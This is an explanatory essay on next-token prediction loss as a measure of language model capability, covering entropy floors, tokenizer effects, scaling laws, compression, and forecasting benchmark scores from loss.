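# Next-token prediction loss as a measure of what language models can do

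## What next-token loss measures

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Next-token loss, or simply the loss, measures how well those probabilities predict real text, with a lower loss meaning better prediction. Developers train models to lower the loss and use it to track progress from one model to the next. Users want working code, sound reasoning and correct answers, which the loss does not measure directly. Performance on these tasks has mostly improved as the loss has fallen, closely enough that developers plan very large training runs around the loss, but the link is empirical and has exceptions.

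### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which made loss the field's standard measure of progress, used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

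At each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. To score the model, one looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages over all n positions:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token | all tokens before it)

Suppose a text begins "The train to Leeds" and continues "was delayed by forty". A model might give the four new tokens these probabilities:

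| Token that came next | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| was | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| delayed | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| by | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| forty | 0.1 | 2.303 |

The negative log probabilities add up to 4.605, and their average, the loss, is 1.15. The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural; with base 2 the same loss is 1.66 bits. Half of the total comes from "forty", because the model gave it a low probability and the negative logarithm of a low probability is large.

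Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 3.16. A model that spread its probability evenly over 3.16 tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses both names for the same calculation.

Developers measure the loss on text kept out of training, called validation text, because a model can score well on its training text by memorising it. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for this purpose.

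### A floor that nobody knows

Nothing in "The train to Leeds was delayed by" settles whether the next word is "forty" or "ten". Some of the loss therefore belongs to the text, and no model can remove it. Write P for the true probabilities of the text and Q for the model's. On average over the text,

expected loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy, the average of −ln P, which is the loss of a model whose probabilities are exactly right. KL(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(P/Q) over text drawn from P. It is zero when the model's probabilities equal P and positive otherwise.

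If "ten" follows such a sentence 75% of the time and "forty" 25% of the time, the entropy is 0.56 nats. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69 nats. The difference, 0.13 nats, is the model's divergence, and training can reduce the loss by at most that amount.

For real text the split can't be computed, because nobody knows P. We only have samples of text, and a good model's loss on them gives an upper bound on the entropy. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next character of English passages and estimated the entropy at roughly 1 bit per character. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran a language model with 70 billion parameters on 925 short stories and measured 2.56 nats per token. At three to four characters per token, that is also about 1 bit per character.

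In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) gave four models increasingly long stretches of preceding text and measured their loss on the next character. On web pages, the loss was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off. On poems, it did seem to level off, at a higher value. For any fixed amount of context, the lowest achievable loss should be above zero as long as more than one continuation remains possible, but these results don't show how far above. Scheibner and colleagues leave open an old conjecture that the entropy per character approaches zero as the context grows without limit.

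The significance of a fall in loss depends on the lowest loss any model could achieve. A fall from 2.0 to 1.9 nats removes half of the avoidable loss if that floor is 1.8, but only a fifteenth if it is 0.5.

### Different texts and different tokenizers

Entropy varies with the kind of text, so losses on different kinds of text are not comparable. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports losses on many kinds of text for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In bits per byte, a unit explained below, Chinchilla scored 0.337 on computer code from GitHub, 0.667 on web pages and 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems. Code is full of repetition and fixed syntax, which make much of it easy to predict, so these scores don't show that Chinchilla was three times better at programming than at mathematics. Losses are comparable when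 two models are tested on the same text. Gopher, an older and larger model from the same laboratory, scored 0.377 on the GitHub code, which is worse than Chinchilla's score, and Chinchilla also did better on every other kind of text.

Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. One tokenizer might split a 400-byte passage into 100 tokens and another into 80. (A byte is the unit in which computers store text, one per character for plain English.) Suppose two models, one on each tokenizer, give the whole passage the same probability, for a total loss of 200 nats. Their losses are 2.0 and 2.5 nats per token, though their predictions are equally good.

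The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × loss ÷ ln 2

Both models now score 0.72 bits per byte. This measure fixes the problem because two models that give every text the same probability get the same score.

Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although papers often call it independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) demonstrate the dependence in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* by scoring untrained models that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored better than smaller or larger ones. Common tokenizers make single tokens out of frequent strings, so even equal probabilities over the vocabulary favour ordinary text over gibberish,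 and some vocabularies do this more than others. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can give all such untrained models the same score while also giving equal scores to equal predictions and reserving its best score for the true probabilities.

A smaller bias arises because some words can be split into tokens in several ways. A model may put some probability on "choc" followed by "olate" as well as on "chocolate", but the standard calculation counts only the version the tokenizer produces. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for measuring loss across many kinds of text, recommends using one shared vocabulary where possible and bits per byte otherwise.

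When models use different tokenizers, lower bits per byte also doesn't reliably go with better answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared bits per byte with results on four benchmarks covering grammar, mathematics and programming for 85 models. Another researcher had trained these models from the same network on the same documents, each with a different tokenizer. The correlations ran from +0.02 to −0.30, where −1 would be a perfect link. The benchmark results were noisy and the models did not differ widely in skill, so this is weak evidence about loss in general, but it is a good reason to distrust small differences in bits per byte between models with different tokenizers.

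### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a modern language model in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses an enormous body of text, divided into batches. For each batch, the training program computes the loss and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that came next slightly more probable. Kaplan and colleagues typically made 250,000 such adjustments per model, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to follow instructions.

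Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training strengthens those that earn a reward, such as programs that pass their tests. Raschka's summary is that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

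Loss figures normally describe the base model. Post-training shifts the model's probabilities towards the responses the developer wants, so its loss on ordinary text no longer cleanly measures what it learned in pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes the loss record OpenAI published in November 2026, which covered 13 base models on one fixed set of the company's own code.

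### The scaling law for loss

The loss became central to the field because it falls predictably as models are scaled up. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the amount of computation, as long as the other two are large enough not to limit it. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. Details such as the depth and width of the network had little effect.

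A pure power law would eventually carry the loss to zero, which the entropy of text forbids. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor in it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" models loss as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest loss the formula allows, which the paper interprets as the entropy of natural text. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by less than 0.02 nats.

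The floor in this formula, E, is estimated by curve fitting, and the estimate varies between fits. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and got E = 1.82. They traced much of the difference from the original estimate to an optimiser that had stopped too early, and one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports values between 1.89 and 1.91 from the Chinchilla data. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the formula gives Chinchilla nearly the same loss as before, 1.97 nats, but puts it 0.16 nats above the floor instead of 0.25.

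There is also no agreed theory behind the formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes that the formula is easy to interpret but often fits worse than the alternatives. This does little harm within the range of the data, but the uncertainty can be very large far outside it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) reanalysed four published sets of training runs and extended the fitted curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in each. Among curves that matched the existing data at least as well as the standard fit, estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

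Even a perfect scaling law would predict only a model's loss, not whether the model can prove a theorem or fix a bug. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues left open whether further falls in loss would bring gains on language tasks, and warned that a smooth loss curve could hide abrupt changes in what models can do.

### Loss as a proxy for capability

A capability is something people care about that a model can do under stated conditions of prompting or further training. The conditions matter because the same base model may fail a question without examples but answer it after seeing a few. A task score is a measured result on a particular test, such as the share of correct answers. It is evidence about a capability, but it also depends on the test's format and scoring. A proxy is a quantity that people measure or optimise in place of the one they want. Loss is a convenient proxy for capability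 because it needs no graders, every token of text contributes to it, and it changes smoothly even when a model fails every question on a hard test.

One use of the proxy is to forecast how a larger model will perform before paying to train it. A developer trains a series of small models, fits a scaling law to their losses and uses it to predict the loss of a much larger model. To predict what the larger model will be able to do, the developer also needs a second relation, from loss to task scores, which has its own errors.

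Developers also use loss to choose between training recipes. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text. Their analysis implied that Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was far too large for its 300 billion training tokens. They used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size, on over four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on loss and on a large range of tasks. The resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, minimises only training loss for a fixed amount of training computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter when they want a small model that is cheap to run.

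Such comparisons can also go wrong at much smaller scales. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. When they tried only 4 settings of the training hyperparameters (choices such as the learning rate) at each size, they could see no law, but with 256 settings the law was accurate. They then used small runs to settle where a transformer, the standard network design, should rescale its internal signals. Rescaling them before each block worked better as the models grew. A careless version of the same experiment could have picked the wrong design just because that design was better tuned.

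The most recent use of the loss is to compare models from different developers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes it as a common metric for these comparisons and as a basis for shared safety standards. Of the uses of loss as a proxy for ability, this one has the strictest requirements. Developers would have to score their models on the same text, keep that text out of everyone's training data, and account for their different tokenizers. A given loss would also have to indicate much the same ability in models that differ in size, design and training data.

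## Why better prediction should bring ability, and what the average hides

Many researchers expect a model that predicts text better to be more capable in general. Their usual argument starts from compression and has four premises. Facts, reasoning and people's intentions all help to produce text. To keep improving its predictions, a model eventually has to represent those causes. Training finds such representations and doesn't stop at surface patterns. People can use whatever the model represents.

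Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, illustrated this argument in a March 2023 conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang (transcribed in Thompson 2023, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*). He described a model reading a complicated detective novel. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the model has to predict the next word. Working out what the clues imply will help it much more than knowing which names are common in English. Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" and argued that a network which compresses text very well must have learned some representation of the process that produced it.

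In the post that proposes loss as a shared metric, Pachocki makes the bolder claim that the many techniques developers use are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data.

### Prediction as compression

Prediction and compression are mathematically linked. In 1948 Shannon proved that no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of its source. Arithmetic coding comes very close to that limit when it has the right probabilities, and a language model can supply the probabilities. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues explain how this works in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023).

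The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to the actual next token, divides that part in the same way, and repeats this for each token. In the earlier example, "The train to Leeds" is followed by "was delayed by forty". The model gave "was" a probability of 0.5, which leaves an interval of width 0.5. "Delayed" narrows it to 0.125, "by" to 0.1 and "forty" to 0.01. The code is a binary fraction that picks out the final interval, and narrower intervals need more digits. An interval of width 0.01 needs −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits in theory and at most 8 in practice, while storing the same 21 characters at one byte each takes 168 bits. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text.

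Those 6.64 bits are the model's loss of 1.66 bits per token multiplied by four tokens. Training a model to lower its loss therefore trains it to compress.

Delétang and colleagues tried this on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The percentages below are the compressed size as a share of the original size.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
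|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

Chinchilla beat the specialised formats on images and speech, although its training data consisted of web text, code and books. (The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech.) The model must have picked up the regularities of each image or recording from the earlier bytes in the same 2,048-byte chunk. The small transformer, by contrast, compressed Wikipedia better than gzip did but more than doubled the size of the images and speech, so a model can predict one kind of data well and others very badly.

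These figures don't count the model itself, which the receiver also needs to decompress the data. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so including it makes the compressed version of one gigabyte of data about 140 times larger than the original. Leaving the model out matters because a big enough model could simply store the data, though using validation text removes most of that concern.

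The equivalence between prediction and compression does not by itself show what a model can do. Delétang and colleagues write that there is "no strong guarantee" that a good compressor will generate good text, since small errors can accumulate as a model continues from its own output. They add that lower loss has often gone with better generation in practice.

### A test on 31 models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether models that compress text better also score higher on tasks. They ran 31 public language models from many organisations, including some specialised in code or mathematics, on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning. They measured compression in bits per character on about 100 million characters or more of text for each area, using web pages, Python code from GitHub, and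 mathematics papers respectively. They chose recent text to reduce the chance that the models had seen it in training, and gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context.

The correlation between average bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93, and about −0.95 within each of the three areas. A straight line fitted to the averages had a typical error of 3.1 percentage points, not much more than scores can shift when the prompt changes. The models differed in size, tokenizer and training data. Mixtral and Jamba, which had designs quite unlike the others, both fell close to the line for coding.

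The result depends on measuring the loss on suitable text. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code, the correlation was much weaker. For MMLU, a benchmark drawn largely from exams and textbooks, the correlation strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93 when they replaced web pages with textbooks. For mathematics problems that a model solves by writing a program, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers correlated more strongly with scores than loss on either alone.

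Huang and colleagues also left the three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit, because these models assigned suspiciously high probabilities to benchmark problems and had probably been trained on them. That is a sound reason, but leaving out models that lie above the fitted line strengthens the correlation. DeepSeek's coding models also lay above the line, and they suspected task-specific training data but couldn't confirm it.

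The study covers base models, fairly short contexts and abilities the models already had. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) objects that earlier work treated code as a branch of natural language, even though code has strict syntax and formally defined abstractions. A straight-line trend also can't continue indefinitely, because scores can't exceed 100%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, average accuracy was already above 80% and the models had become hard to tell apart.

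Larger models trained on more and better data tend to have both a lower loss and higher scores, so the correlation between the two doesn't establish that one causes the other. We would expect these results if better prediction brings ability, but they don't show that lowering the loss in some other way would raise the scores by the same amount.

### What good prediction requires

One objection is that a file compressor understands nothing. Gzip, which works by building a dictionary of strings, shrank Wikipedia to under a third of its size in tests by Delétang and colleagues. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, replies that even this depends on some sensitivity to structure, but concedes that compression alone doesn't determine what is understood. It contrasts the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a stenographer. Both compress, but they differ in the predictive power they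 get from it.

This reply seems right to me in general, but it weakens the argument by replacing a claim about compression with a claim about which structure a compressor has found.

A model can lower its loss a lot by learning repeated strings, grammar and stock phrases. At some point those methods must stop lowering the loss, but we can't tell from the argument at what loss that happens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

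Theory offers some support for the idea that the best predictor captures the process behind the data. Delétang and colleagues describe the Solomonoff predictor, an idealised predictor S that combines the predictions of every possible program and gives a program q of ℓ(q) bits a weight of 2^−ℓ(q). For any text x,

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

S needs at most ℓ(q) more bits than q to encode the text, however long the text is. Suppose a program of one million bits captured how a body of text came about. Over a billion tokens of that text, S's average loss would exceed the program's by at most a thousandth of a bit per token. However, nobody can run the Solomonoff predictor, and the bound doesn't carry over to a transformer trained in the ordinary way.

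The evidence for real networks comes from individual cases. Sutskever's favourite is a small network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Researchers found that a single unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative, though nobody had trained the network to do this. He also notes that networks trained only on text can learn that red is closer to orange than to blue. These cases show that networks can learn the causes behind a text in training, but not that they usually do, or that they learn the causes a user needs.

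*Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), an essay on why scaling laws exist, describes deep networks as very general compressors of structure and suggests that the laws arise because natural data contain ever rarer features. If so, each further fall in loss comes from learning rarer structure than before.

### When the decisive tokens are rare

The loss is an average over all tokens, and a task may turn on very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 decides whether an answer is right, and a better model raises the probability of that token from 0.5 to 0.9. If nothing else changes, the loss falls by

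ln(0.9/0.5) ÷ 10,000 = 0.588 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.00006 nats

The model has gone from being right half the time on the decisive token to being right nine times in ten, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.00006 nats, which would not show in a loss reported to three decimal places. Doubling Chinchilla's parameters would lower the loss about 300 times as much, according to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. A model could also lower its loss by 0.00006 nats by making every token 0.006% more probable, with no noticeable effect on any answer.

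Sutskever's detective novel example has the same problem. With ten equally likely suspects, a model that can't tell which one is guilty has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, on the culprit's name. Solving the mystery removes that loss once. Averaged over a 100,000-token novel, the improvement is about 0.00002 nats per token, and a model might gain more by learning how the author punctuates dialogue.

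In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found a real case of a skill concentrated in a small share of tokens. They compared transformers with designs that need less computation because they replace attention, the transformer's mechanism for relating each token to earlier ones. Most of these designs were gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens using filters fixed by training. They trained the models on the same 10 billion tokens, then separated the validation tokens that a model could predict by recalling something earlier in the passage from the rest. For example, if a text has mentioned Tim Rice and "Tim" appears again, "Rice" is a good guess. To exclude phrases the models might have memorised, they counted only pairs of tokens that were uncommon in the training data.

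These recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap between attention and the other designs, on average. A comparison of two small models shows how this happens:

| Model | Loss on all tokens | Loss on recall tokens | Loss on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 125 million parameters | 2.40 | 0.77 | 2.52 |
| Hyena (gated convolution), 158 million parameters | 2.45 | 1.61 | 2.51 |

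The attention model and Hyena differed by only 0.05 nats overall, but by 0.84 nats on the recall tokens, where the attention model typically gave the right token more than twice the probability that Hyena did. Hyena was very slightly ahead on all other tokens. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters predicted recall tokens less well than an attention model with 70 million.

The study also gives some support to loss as a measure, because loss on ordinary text exposed a defect that purpose-built tests had missed, once researchers separated out the tokens that depend on recall. Gated convolutions had perfectly solved earlier artificial recall exercises, but those exercises asked for one recall per passage from a small vocabulary, while real text often requires several. *Just read twice* (2024) later used the same split to study recall in another family of efficient models. *Neural Neural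 Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a method that forecasts task scores better than methods using average validation loss, and takes this as evidence that the average discards useful information.

Defenders can also rightly point out that a model may get plenty of practice at a skill that hardly moves its average loss, because each training token contributes to the adjustment of the parameters. If predicting only one token in 10,000 requires the skill, Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens would still include 140 million such tokens.

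*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, by Michaud, Liu and colleagues, supposes that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete pieces, which it learns in order of how often they are useful. If the frequencies of use follow a power law, so does the loss, and a smooth curve can be the sum of many small drops, one for each piece learned. On this view, the network learns rare skills later, when the loss is falling slowly. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* likewise argues that small late improvements in loss could be disproportionately valuable, because hard problems may depend on the last few tokens a model gets wrong.

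Both replies support next-token prediction as a way of training models. They give weaker support for using the loss to measure what a model can do, because a small fall in loss might reflect an important new skill or slightly better prediction of punctuation.

### People are poor at next-token prediction

People are worse than language models at predicting the next token, so ability doesn't require skill at this task. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people play a game in which they read a passage of web text and guessed each next token before seeing it. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who guessed more than 500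 tokens scored between 26% and 32%.

Models are trained to assign probabilities to all possible next tokens, not only to guess the likeliest, so a second experiment estimated human perplexity. Since nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens at every step, 54 participants saw two candidates, the real next token and one generated by a small model, and said how likely each was to be the real one. Shlegeris and colleagues used the ratios of these probabilities to calculate an approximate loss. People again did worse than GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters.

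The perplexity result is the weaker of the two because the measure penalises people for poorly calibrated probabilities, and some players found the scoring confusing. Unfamiliar tokens may have hurt the players in both experiments. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap in accuracy shrank considerably. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better because they store more general knowledge than people can, and that a good predictor may still plan badly.

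Even with these reservations, the comparison shows that skill at next-token prediction isn't necessary for ability. The participants were worse than GPT-2 at prediction but could write more coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including details that don't affect coherence. So a model that matches human loss doesn't necessarily match human ability.

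This doesn't refute the argument from compression, under which good enough prediction brings ability, though ability may also have other sources. It even helps with a common doubt about whether a model trained to predict human text could ever do more than match people. Patel raised that doubt in the 2023 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, and Sutskever replied that a good enough predictor could extrapolate how a person of exceptional insight would behave, even if no such person existed. The experiments don't establish that, but they show that a model trained on human text can predict it better than people can.

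### Getting an answer out of a predictor

A base model produces likely continuations of a text, and these may not include the best answer to a question. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) argues that a predictor can encode an answer and still not output it, because a typical document would continue differently. Getting the answer may require putting a great deal of information in the prompt or examining the network's internal state directly.

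Sutskever conceded much the same in 2023, when he said that a predictor of internet text needs further training to become a truthful and helpful assistant. He also called reliability the biggest obstacle to making the models useful.

Pachocki's claim about harnessing is consistent with this, because he treats later training as drawing on what the base model has learned. But Mowshowitz objects that loss measures only pretraining, and he attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. If he is right, developers can make their models much more capable in practice while the loss of the base models hardly changes.

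## Forecasting task scores from loss

Developers usually forecast a large model's task scores in two steps. They predict its loss with a scaling law, then convert that loss into a score with a second curve. Both are fitted to smaller models. This method works well for the average score over many tasks, but much less well for single tasks.

### From compute to loss to score

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For training text, they used C4 and RefinedWeb, which consist of web pages, and RedPajama, which also includes computer code. They trained many of the models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so the scaling law had to account for the ratio of tokens to parameters as well as the amount of compute.

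Gadre and colleagues started from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. Write M = D/N for the number of tokens per parameter, so that N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6). If α and β are equal, the formula becomes

L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^−η) × C^−η

where η = α/2, and a and b are constants to be fitted. The exponent on compute is the same for every M. Training on more tokens per parameter changes the amount of avoidable loss, but not the rate at which it falls as compute grows, so a developer can estimate that rate from cheap runs.

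For the second step, Gadre and colleagues found that the average error rate over a set of tasks follows an exponential curve:

Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate that models approach when their loss is very high, and k and γ determine how far and how fast errors fall as the loss decreases. Since exp(L) is the perplexity, the last term equals k/(perplexity^γ).

With the illustrative values ε = 0.8, k = 3 and γ = 1, a model with a loss of 3.0 nats gets 65% of its answers wrong, a model at 2.5 gets 55% wrong, and a model at 2.0 gets 39% wrong. Equal drops in loss improve the score more as loss gets lower, so the same mistake in the loss forecast throws off the predicted score more for better models. Over a narrow range the curve is almost straight, so it is compatible with the straight line that Huang and colleagues fitted to 31 public models.

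The formula also implies a lowest possible error rate, reached when the loss L falls to its minimum, E. With the same illustrative constants, that rate is 25% if E is 1.69, as Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, and 31% if E is 1.82, as Besiroglu and colleagues estimated. Because E is uncertain, the best score any model could reach is uncertain too.

Gadre and colleagues tested the method on a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens of RedPajama. It has M = 20 and C = 6 × 6.9 billion × 138 billion, or about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations. The forecast went as follows:

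1. They fitted the loss curve to five models with at most 411 million parameters, which together took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than half a percent of the large model's compute. The predicted loss was within 0.7% of the measured loss.
2. They added a model with 1.4 billion parameters and fitted the curve from loss to average error. This brought the total to 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, about a twentieth of the large model's compute.
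3. They put the predicted loss into the second curve. The resulting error rate, averaged over 17 tasks, was within 0.05% of the measured rate.

These are relative errors. If the true error rate were 50%, a relative error of 0.05% would be a miss of 0.025 percentage points.

Some of that precision was probably luck. The same method missed by 2.9% for a model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, and by 3.6% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens of RedPajama. Small models were enough to predict the loss, but when Gadre and colleagues removed the 1.4-billion-parameter model from the second fit, which predicts scores, the 0.05% error grew to 10.6%.

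The forecasts for single tasks were much worse. The table gives relative errors for the models with 6.9 billion parameters.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.9% |

If a model got 40% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, a forecast with a relative error of 80% would have been either 8% or 72%. An average over several tasks is easier to predict than a score on one task because random fluctuations on different tasks partly cancel and one unusual task has little effect on the average.

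The choice of tasks seems to matter less than one might expect. Gadre and colleagues picked the 17 tasks from a set of 46 by keeping those on which some model with 154 million parameters beat chance by at least 10 percentage points. That favours tasks on which small models already show progress, but the forecast for the average of all 46 was also within 3%. The method was also useful for ranking models. Among nine models with at least 1.4 billion parameters, the predicted and actual orders had a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

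### Using the loss on correct answers

For a single task, a developer can replace the loss on general text with the loss on that task's correct answers. Meta did this in 2024 to forecast how its Llama 3 model would score on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. The first step predicts the loss on correct answers from compute. The second converts it to accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

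accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Since accuracy rises as loss falls, k is negative, and its size determines how steep the curve is. When loss is very high, accuracy is about b, which is normally the accuracy from guessing. The highest possible accuracy is a + b, and L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between b and a + b.

The loss on correct answers leaves out punctuation, stock phrases and everything else in ordinary text that has little to do with the task. This helps with the rarity of decisive tokens, but the second step is still hard. If b = 0.25, a = 0.65, L₀ = 1 and k = −6, a model with a loss of 1.5 scores 28%, one at 1.3 scores 34%, and one at 0.5 scores 87%. On a test of 500 questions, sampling noise alone shifts a score near 30% by about 2 points. If all the small models have losses between 1.5 and 1.3, their scores indicate only roughly where the steep part of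 the curve begins and give almost no information about where it ends.

Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty. Scoring software takes the log probability of the right answer, converts it to a probability, divides by the total probability of the listed options, and checks whether the right answer has the largest share. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that these steps progressively weaken the relationship between performance and scale. The later steps weaken it because they bring in the wrong options, whose probabilities also change as models grow.

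An invented question with four options shows how this can happen:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Probability of the most likely wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Probability of the other two answers together | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Right answer's share of the four options | 50% | 40% |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 nats | 2.81 nats |
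| Mark | correct | incorrect |

The larger model gives the right answer three times the probability that the smaller model does, so its loss on that answer is 1.1 nats lower, but it gets the question wrong. Test writers choose wrong options that sound plausible, and a better predictor of text may assign those options more probability too. Some of these reversals cancel over many questions, but a reliable forecast of accuracy would still have to predict the probabilities of particular wrong answers as well as the right one.

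### How often the curve fits

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used and looked at each one separately. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved along the smooth curve that a forecast assumes. The other 28 showed one of five patterns:

- **Inverse:** scores fell as the loss improved.
- **Nonmonotonic:** scores changed direction, for example rising and then falling.
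- **Noisy:** scores improved, but with too much scatter for a reliable forecast.
- **Trendless:** scores showed no consistent relationship with loss.
- **Breakthrough:** scores stayed low and then rose quickly, as with emergent abilities.

The average score can still be forecast accurately, because the average of many irregular curves can be smooth. A developer could predict a model's average score to within a few percent and still be badly wrong about the task a customer cares about.

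The models in this audit were small, and some of the tasks were very hard for them. By Gadre and colleagues' threshold, 29 of the 46 tasks gave little useful signal in models with 154 million parameters. Many of the irregular curves may reflect scores close to guessing, but not all of them can, because CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, passed the threshold and still had a nonmonotonic curve. This explanation is also a limited defence of forecasting, because forecasters have to work with small models.

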